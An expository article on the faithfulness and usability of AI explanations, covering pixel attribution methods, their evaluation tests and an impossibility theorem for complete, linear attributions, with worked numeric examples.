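# Faithful explanations and usable explanations of AI models: simulatability and the limits of pixel attribution

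## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and to be usable

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make AI models' behaviour understandable to people. Most current models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their developers often cannot say why an input led to a particular output. Researchers have built many methods that produce an explanation afterwards. Some return a short rule or a paragraph of text. For images, the usual product is an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), a picture that gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to the output. Any of these explanations can misdescribe the model, and even an accurate one can leave its reader unable to predict what the model will do next.

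Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue, so a photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is 150,528 numbers. The classifier combines these with its weights, a large set of numbers it learned in training, to produce one number per category. This number is usually a probability, for example 0.92 for "wolf", 0.07 for "husky" and almost zero for every other category. The category with the highest number becomes the label. The output doesn't show whether the ears, the fur or the snow in the background decided the result.

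One way to explain such a classifier is to list all its parameters and operations. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is always possible and that the list describes the network perfectly. By the paper's count, ResNet, a popular design for image classification, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A person doing one operation per second, day and night, would need more than 300 years to work out a single label, so nobody can use the list to predict an output, even though it determines every one.

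At the other extreme is a one-line rule such as "if there is snow in the picture, the answer is 'wolf'". A child could apply this rule, but whether it is true depends on the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier for which it was true. The rule is just as easy to read but false for a classifier that relies on the shape of the muzzle.

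### Four properties that come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating whether an explanation is true of the model with whether it convinces people. The literature has never settled on one vocabulary for these two qualities, but four terms cover most of what matters here.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many papers call it faithfulness or correctness. The list of weights has fidelity but none of the other three properties, because a reader can't understand it, find it convincing, or use it to predict anything.

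Some authors define fidelity more narrowly. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), it is the degree to which a simple model reproduces the outputs of a complicated one. But a model can reproduce another's outputs while computing them differently, as Rudin (2018) showed in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again using only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that imitates the first could then arrive at the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. This rule would reproduce the predictions fairly well, even though the first model doesn't use race. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the stronger claim that, because features correlate, an explanation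 can agree with a model on every output while using entirely different features.

An explanation shorter than the model cannot be completely faithful to it. Rudin argues that an explanation faithful in every respect would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. If explanations are right 90% of the time, Rudin adds, a reader who cannot tell which 10% are wrong has no reason to trust any of them. Rudin therefore recommends that high-stakes decisions use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that every explanation is an approximation that loses information. Because critics can always find a counterexample, they propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues had already proposed a similar standard, local fidelity, which requires an explanation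 to match the model's behaviour only near the input being explained.

For image classifiers, it is hard to avoid treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Rudin's alternative, using inherently interpretable models, is strongest for tables of meaningful features, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. But treating faithfulness as a matter of degree doesn't resolve the worry about the unknown 10%, because a reader still needs some way of knowing where the explanation holds.

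Comprehensibility is how well a given reader can understand an explanation and reason with it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine-learning engineer may be comfortable with a small network of conditional probabilities, while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. (*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses the word more strictly, for understanding how information is presented as opposed to what it contains.) A comprehensible explanation can still be implausible or false. Suppose an explanation says that a classifier answers "wolf" whenever the top left pixel is darker than the bottom right one. Anyone can follow and apply this rule, but hardly anyone would believe it, and if it is false of the classifier, it will not help anyone predict the classifier's answers.

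Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Suppose the snow-driven classifier comes with the sentence "the animal's craniofacial morphology is characteristic of *Canis lupus*". The sentence sounds expert, but most readers would not know from it what to look for in the next photograph, and it leaves out the snow that the classifier relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the combination of high plausibility and low fidelity possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction about a defendant, along with a persuasive account of the model's reasoning, and believes the account. Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a self-explanation, an account in words of why they gave an answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training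 on large amounts of human text and on human feedback makes such accounts coherent and persuasive without making them accurate.

Simulatability has had two meanings. In one, set out in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), it is a property of the model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By this definition, simulatability depends on the model's size, whatever its type. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules, even though each rule is readable. Trees are a partial exception, because the path from the root to one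 answer may be short enough for a person to trace even when the whole tree is too large to take in. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's definition to separate models that a person can inspect whole from those that are too big.

Tests with human readers need a different definition of simulatability, namely how well a person can predict the model's outputs. Researchers usually measure this with and without an explanation to see what the explanation adds. This definition applies to models of any size because the person only has to predict the answer correctly, by any method. For the same reason, simulatability in this sense can occur without the other three properties. Imagine software that prints a page of random numbers beside each photograph, on grey paper when the classifier's answer is "wolf" and on white paper otherwise. The numbers are meaningless, unpersuasive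 and unconnected to the model, but after a few examples a reader will predict every answer from the paper's colour.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described the two prediction tasks that most later work has built on. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who understands that the classifier relies on snow should answer "wolf" when shown a husky standing in snow. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the model's output for the input. In the original version, they must say what would have to change for the model to give some other, desired output. In a close variant, they are told the change and must predict the result, such as the label the model would give if grass replaced the snow in the husky photograph.

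### From the model to the reader

To work, an explanation must match the model and give the reader a correct understanding of it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the promise of explanation depends on both. They note that a large literature measures whether explanations match models, but hardly anyone has tested whether a closer match produces better understanding. The list of weights matches the model but doesn't help the reader understand it, while the false rule about snow is easy to understand but doesn't match the model. A less obvious failure, documented in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), is that people can infer something that a true and simple explanation doesn't contain, for instance that the feature it mentions is the most important one.

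In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union in effect required explanations to be both faithful and usable. A company cannot meet its duty to explain such a decision by providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A list of weights would fail for the same reason. The explanation must also cover the procedures and principles that the company actually applied, and the person concerned must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision and how far different data would have changed the result. That last requirement comes close to counterfactual simulation.

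How much a test can establish about either link depends on who takes part in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help. It measures what people ultimately care about, and it is slow and expensive.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the human readers but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong here.
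- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula stands in for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation or a score for fidelity.

Functionally-grounded scores take few resources to compute and can be used to check an explanation against the model, but on their own they cannot show that a reader has understood the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider these scores most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation being evaluated.

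Conversely, good performance by people using an explanation does not show that the explanation matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. They do better with the system than without it, although none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer. People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, if they knew the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

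### Prediction as a test of understanding

People can feel that they understand something when they do not, so their own reports of understanding are poor evidence. Researchers can instead score how well people predict a model's outputs. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, so nobody has to know how the model works to mark the test, and the same test can compare a rule, a heatmap and a paragraph of text. The test also resembles what people want explanations for, since someone who supervises a classifier needs to know in advance which pictures it will get wrong.

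Baer and colleagues state that if people have no prior knowledge or visual intuition to fall back on, predicting a model's output better than chance should require some grasp of its decision rule. Photographs seldom meet this condition. A person who recognises a husky will guess that a competent classifier answers "husky", and will usually be right without looking at the explanation. A comparison group that does the same task without explanations is therefore especially important for image classifiers.

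A more basic objection is that prediction is only one part of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding in terms of abilities, which it sorts into six groups: recognising what a piece of information refers to, assessing whether an output is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing such a system. The paper's example is software that ranks job applicants. An experienced careers consultant may predict that an applicant will rank highly. A rejected applicant needs to know what to change in the next application, which means reasoning backwards from a desired result to what would produce it. An auditor needs to assess whether the rankings are fair and predict whether they will stay fair. Abilities later in the list tend to be more demanding,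 although Speith and colleagues do not treat the order as strict.

A person can learn to predict a model's outputs purely by watching its inputs and outputs. The consultant may have no idea how the model produces the ranking. Someone can therefore score high in forward simulation and still be unable to say why the model behaves as it does, or to correct it.

Some philosophers would deny that abilities amount to understanding. Someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it, recite an explanation without grasping it, or predict correctly by luck. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but defend their approach on practical grounds, because abilities are observable and different people need different ones. To address recitation and luck, they call for better tests, in which people must put an explanation in their own words or predict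 the outcomes of a range of altered cases.

Altered cases are especially useful for identifying readers who predict well for the wrong reason. The rule about race in Rudin's example does well in forward simulation as long as race, age and criminal record vary together. If only the person's race changes, the rule implies a different prediction, but the model's output stays the same. The reader who relied on grey paper also does badly when someone edits the photo to replace the snow with grass and asks for the new label before the software prints a new page.

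## What a pixel attribution map computes

An attribution map of the husky photograph appears to show which pixels made the classifier output "wolf". To compute the map, a method has to replace the word "made" with an exact calculation, and different calculations can produce different maps for the same classifier and photograph. All the methods below start from a trained classifier, an input x (the list of pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on) and one category. In the formulas, f(x) is the classifier's output for that category, either its probability or the raw score from which the probability is computed.

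### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The gradient measures sensitivity. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that number rose very slightly while the others stayed the same:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into maps for image classifiers. A single backward pass through the network, from output to input, computes all the slopes. Each pixel has three, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest. A bright spot on the map therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, but the map doesn't show in which direction.

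Gradient maps tend to be speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that this happens because the slopes fluctuate over tiny distances. When they changed a photograph too little for a person to notice, the slopes for a single pixel varied widely even though the label stayed correct. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. The averaged map measures the output's average sensitivity across slightly different versions of the picture. Smilkov and colleagues chose the settings by eye, using about 50 copies and noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They conceded that the speckle might be faithful, since scattered pixels might really matter to the network, so the cleaner look of a SmoothGrad map is evidence that the map is plausible, not that it is faithful.

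Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when a classifier already gives "wolf" a probability near 1, slightly less snow in the image may barely change that probability, even if the snow produced it.

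### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the photograph with a reference input x′, often an all-black image. It fades the reference into the photograph, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the photograph, and in practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. In the flat-topped example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the change of 2 in x gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

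Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the model's output for an image, f(x), and its output for a baseline image, f(x′), among the pixels. The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For example, if the probability of "wolf" is 0.92 for a photograph and 0.02 for a black baseline image, the scores sum to 0.90.

It is also linear: if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of linearity for models that add up a separate function of each feature. Each feature's score must then be the one it would get if its own function were the whole model. The paper proves that methods with both completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at some questions about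 a model's behaviour, even though both properties seem desirable in an explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is also complete and linear. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's score is the average change it produces over all possible orders. With 10,000 pixels there are far too many orders to try, so practical versions work from samples, and they can score patches instead of single pixels.

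An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so SHAP has to fill in absent features. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values those features might take, which makes the reference a set of inputs instead of a single image. They prove that only one way of assigning scores satisfies completeness and two further conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes the treatment of absent features is already fixed, and that this choice affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues also made a uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples, and it proves corrected versions under additional conditions.

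Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree even with the same reference. For example, consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). On the straight path between the points, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from their reference values. In both orders, the minimum rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input changes, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

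### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

Occlusion produces an attribution map without calculus. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct category at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. Each score is the drop in output when grey replaces only that part of the image. If either of two cues is enough for the network to identify the category, hiding one at a time may change little, and both will then score low.

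Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, looks inside the network. The layers of a convolutional network, the type behind many image classifiers, hold a stack of grids. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the category's score with respect to every cell of the grids in a late layer, and average within each grid. This gives one weight per grid.
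2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
3. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

The map shows where the late-layer patterns that favour the category occurred. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for the cat highlights only the cat, which many gradient-based maps fail to do. However, the map is coarse. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The map's smooth outlines come from enlarging this grid. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map shows where the cat is without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". The method remains standard teaching material, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) covers it directly after gradient maps.

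### One function, several correct answers

The differences are easy to check with a two-input model, f = x₁·x₂. The input is (2, 3), so the output is 6, and the reference input is (0, 0).

| Method | Calculation | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope for each number is the value of the other | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope times change: 1.5 × 2 and 1 × 3 | 3 | 3 |
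| SHAP | Average of 0 (added first) and 6 (added second) | 3 | 3 |
| Occlusion | Output falls from 6 to 0 when either number becomes 0 | 6 | 6 |

All four rows are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input. Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.3, while raising x₂ by 0.1 increases it by 0.2. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the output of 6 into two equal shares. Occlusion measures how much the output falls when each number is removed, and its scores add up to 12 because removing either one reduces the product to zero.

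If the reference input changes to (1, 1), the gradient stays at (3, 2) because it doesn't use a reference. Integrated Gradients becomes (2, 3), which adds up to 6 − 1 = 5, and occlusion becomes (3, 4). The gradient still ranks x₁ first, but the other two now rank x₂ first, although the model and the input are the same.

The choice of reference matters just as much for photographs. With a black reference, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues describe this side effect for methods that multiply slopes by pixel values. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They acknowledge that an image of random noise would qualify as well as a black one, and nothing in the classifier determines which to use.

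### Deletion and insertion tests

A pixel's true contribution is unknown, so researchers score a map's fidelity indirectly, most commonly by altering the pixels it ranks highly and measuring how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests. The deletion test removes the highest-scored pixels first and plots the category's probability against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area under the curve indicates a better map. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area is better.

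Choosing what to fill the gaps with also involves a trade-off. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred patch. For insertion, they prefer blur, because pixels restored on a plain background can form misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that a classifier might label "balloon".

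Both tests use only the order of the scores, so maps that look very different to a reader can get the same results. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, changed how concentrated a map looked without changing the ranking of its pixels, and the map's results on both tests stayed the same.

The results of these tests also depend on the choice of reference input. In the x₁·x₂ example, suppose that deleting a number means setting it to 1. Deleting x₂ first takes the output from 6 to 2, while deleting x₁ first takes it only to 3. The gradient therefore scores worse for ranking x₁ first, although its slopes are correct. If deleting means setting to 0, either order takes the output to 0 after the first deletion, so the test cannot distinguish between the methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from theory and examples,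 that the ranking of attribution methods on both tests is highly sensitive to this choice.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists other settings that matter, such as the size of the regions removed and whether the test tracks the predicted category or the correct one. These categories differ whenever the classifier is wrong, and people often want explanations in those cases.

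Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. Gomez and colleagues compared five methods on a classifier of bird species. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, came first on deletion but third on insertion, where another variant, Score-CAM, came first. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the shape of the maps, with sharp maps doing well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It favours deletion because that test starts from the real photograph rather than an artificial image far from it.

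Recent work often combines the insertion and deletion tests into one score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and presents a method that optimises maps directly for these curves. A high score on a test is weak evidence of broader fidelity when the method has been tuned to that test. The paper therefore also reports other measures, including the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted category.

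Neither test shows why the model chose one category over a similar one. Hiding the whole animal will lower the probability of "wolf", but that doesn't reveal what separated "wolf" from "husky". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes measures that compare a category with the categories most similar to it.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion and insertion both feed the classifier pictures unlike any in its training data. Gomez and colleagues found that masking 40% of a photograph was enough to move the network's internal representation of it far from those of ordinary photographs. The classifier's output may therefore fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because important pixels are missing.

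Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the label was still there.

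Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. It computes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the highest-scoring fraction of pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. On three collections of photographs, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

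Retraining removes one confound but introduces another, because the network being tested is no longer the one the map explains. Consider the classifier that relies on snow. A faithful map would highlight the snow, but a network retrained without it could stay accurate by learning to use the muzzle, so ROAR would give the map a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up when the remaining pixels carry the same information, so they remove pixels in several stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. That would catch a cue that eventually disappears, but it still measures what a network could learn from the pictures rather than what the original network used.

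ROAR also favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results level with those of Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that removing a random half of the pixels from bird photographs left retrained accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area cut it to 28%, although neither removal depends on the classifier. They then blurred the maps from various attribution methods, and the average ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons.

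Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, so a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence of higher fidelity. This may partly explain Hooker and colleagues' ranking. They noticed that their two top-ranked methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such confounds.

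### Overlap with a known region

A measure that takes less work compares the map with a region marked by hand. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. Other versions measure how much of the map's total score lies inside that box, or derive a second box from the map and compare it with the hand-drawn one. With this last method, Selvaraju and colleagues reported an error rate of 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network.

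These numbers measure how well a map locates objects, not its fidelity to the classifier, which may not be using the object. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that if a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road loses points. A faithful map of the classifier that relied on snow would likewise lose points for highlighting pixels outside the box around the husky.

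Overlap is a fairer test when researchers control what determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes pictures that contain both a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, and the maps examined highlighted whichever object the network had learned to name. Such tests come close to having a right answer, but only for simple, artificial tasks.

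### The sanity checks of 2018

Some early attribution methods failed a more basic requirement, that a map should depend on the classifier it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

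When the model's weights were randomized, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop barely changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's output by a Grad-CAM map. Both produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any learning. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once, which someone looking only at the map's brightness could have missed.

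Some of the weight test's verdicts on individual methods have not held up. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the results depend on the task and the data, and Guided Backprop passes a modified version of the test that uses the artificial pictures with two objects. The principle behind the test is sounder than these verdicts, because a map that stays the same after its network has lost everything it learned cannot explain what the network learned.

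A map like that is useless to a reader because it is unfaithful. Gradient maps passed both checks, but a person who studies one may still be unable to predict the network's next output.

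## Why an accurate attribution may not predict what the model does next

People who study an attribution map usually want to know how the model's output would change if the picture changed. Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores can mislead them about this, even when computed correctly. For example, snow can have a high score even though less snow would not lower the probability of "wolf". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for methods like these, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing about how a model behaves near an input.

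### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = 0.75x² − x. The output to be explained is −0.25, at x = 1, and the output at the reference input, x = 0, is 0. Complete attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, give scores that add up to the difference between these outputs. Since there is only one feature, they all give it a score of −0.25.

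Although the score is negative, raising x from 1 raises the output, because the slope of f is 1.5x − 1, which is +0.5 at x = 1. A reader could easily predict the opposite by taking the negative score to mean that x is holding the output down and that raising x would lower it further.

The score is negative because Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1. Along that path, f falls until x reaches 2/3, then rises by less than it fell. The score of −0.25 correctly gives the difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0, but it doesn't show how the output changes just above 1.

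A second model, g(x) = −0.25x, has the same output and the same attribution at x = 1, but its output moves the other way when x rises:

| | f(x) = 0.75x² − x | g(x) = −0.25x |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference (x = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Attribution at x = 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Slope at x = 1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | −0.1925 | −0.275 |

A person who sees only the output and the attribution cannot tell which of the two models produced them. Any fixed rule for turning the attribution into a prediction gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

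### What the theorem states

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test to distinguish between two possible behaviours, such as whether or not slightly raising a certain feature raises the model's output. A test is any rule that turns the attribution into a "yes" or a "no". It can be as simple as "yes if the score is positive", or it can combine all the scores in a complicated way, and it may involve chance.

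A test's quality depends on its sensitivity, the probability that it returns "yes" when the behaviour is present, and its specificity, the probability that it returns "no" when the behaviour is absent. Because the user doesn't know which model they are facing, both are worst-case values, the lowest probabilities across all the models under consideration.

A test that ignores the attribution and always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A coin flip has 0.5 and 0.5, and a test that answers "yes" 70% of the time at random has 0.7 and 0.3. The two numbers add up to 1 each time, so their sum has to exceed 1 for a test to be better than guessing. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can have a sum above 1.

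The result assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to change in one region while staying the same in another. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The result also assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour close to the input, and that the reference lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that attribution scores reveal how the model behaves nearby. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

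### How the proof works

The proof generalises the example of f and g:

1. Take one model that has the behaviour near the input and another that lacks it. Build each by adding up a separate function of each feature. Linearity and completeness then fix every score: it is the value of that feature's function at the input minus its value at the reference.
2. Leave both models alone near the input, and change them at the reference until their scores are identical.
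3. The test now receives the same scores from both models, so it answers "yes" with the same probability, q, for both. Its sensitivity can be at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, which add up to 1.

We can apply the second step to f by keeping the curve as it is between 0.9 and 1.1 and redrawing the rest so that the output at the reference is 2 instead of 0. The attribution at x = 1 becomes −0.25 − 2 = −2.25. If the output at the reference is −5, the attribution becomes +4.75. The slope at x = 1 is +0.5 in every case, so we can't learn anything about the slope from the sign or size of the attribution.

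For an image classifier, the reference might be an all-black picture. The network's output for this picture has little to do with how it tells huskies from wolves, and users rarely care about it. But the scores must add up to the difference between the outputs for the husky photograph and the black picture. Changing the output for the black picture therefore changes the scores of pixels in the photograph, even if the network responds to the photograph and everything similar to it exactly as before.

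### Simple models and trained networks

Wrong signs are also common among very simple models, not just models like those in this proof, which may seem contrived. One example is the family f(x) = ax² − x with a between −1 and 1, again at x = 1 with a reference of 0. The attribution is a − 1, which is negative for every a below 1. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is above ½. So for a between ½ and 1, a quarter of the range, the attribution is negative even though raising x raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a similar simple family, using a set of reference inputs spread around 0 instead of the single input 0.

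They also ran experiments on ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was recourse, working out how to change an input to get a different output, as a rejected loan applicant would want to. The other was finding spurious features, those a model relies on but shouldn't, such as the snow behind the husky. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing, which suggests that ordinary training can also produce models whose attributions mislead.

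Using ten networks per dataset matters because networks trained on the same data can rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues studied rankings of features by overall importance, where retraining a model from a different random starting point can reverse the order of two strongly correlated features. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Even if an attribution reveals a lot about one network, it may therefore be a poor guide to the next version of the same system.

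### When attributions do predict nearby behaviour

The theorem does not cover linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. A feature with weight wᵢ, input value xᵢ and reference value x′ᵢ gets the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and dividing that score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives back the weight. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour far from an input does show how it behaves nearby. The sign of a score can still mislead someone who forgets the reference. If the weight is 0.5, the input is −1 and the reference is 0, the score is −0.5, although raising the feature raises the output.

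Nearly linear models behave similarly. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers attributions that are complete and linear, give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output, and change only slightly when the model changes slightly. It proves that such attributions differ from the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and reference by at most an amount proportional to the model's maximum curvature, a measure of how fast its slopes can change.

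For f, the slope times the difference is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the attribution is −0.25. The gap of 0.75 comes from the x² term, the only part of f that curves. The bound on the gap also grows with the number of features. A photograph has so many input numbers that the bound guarantees very little about an image classifier unless the classifier is almost perfectly linear.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. Bilodeau and colleagues note that it gives the right answer when the change is small enough. At x = 1, the slope of +0.5 correctly implies that a slight increase in x raises f and a slight decrease lowers it. But once x falls below 1/3, the output is higher than it was at x = 1. Removing x altogether, by setting it to 0, raises the output by 0.25, which the attribution of −0.25 describes correctly. Neither score shows that the effect of decreasing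 x from 1 switches from lowering the output to raising it at x = 1/3.

### How much a single explanation can rule out

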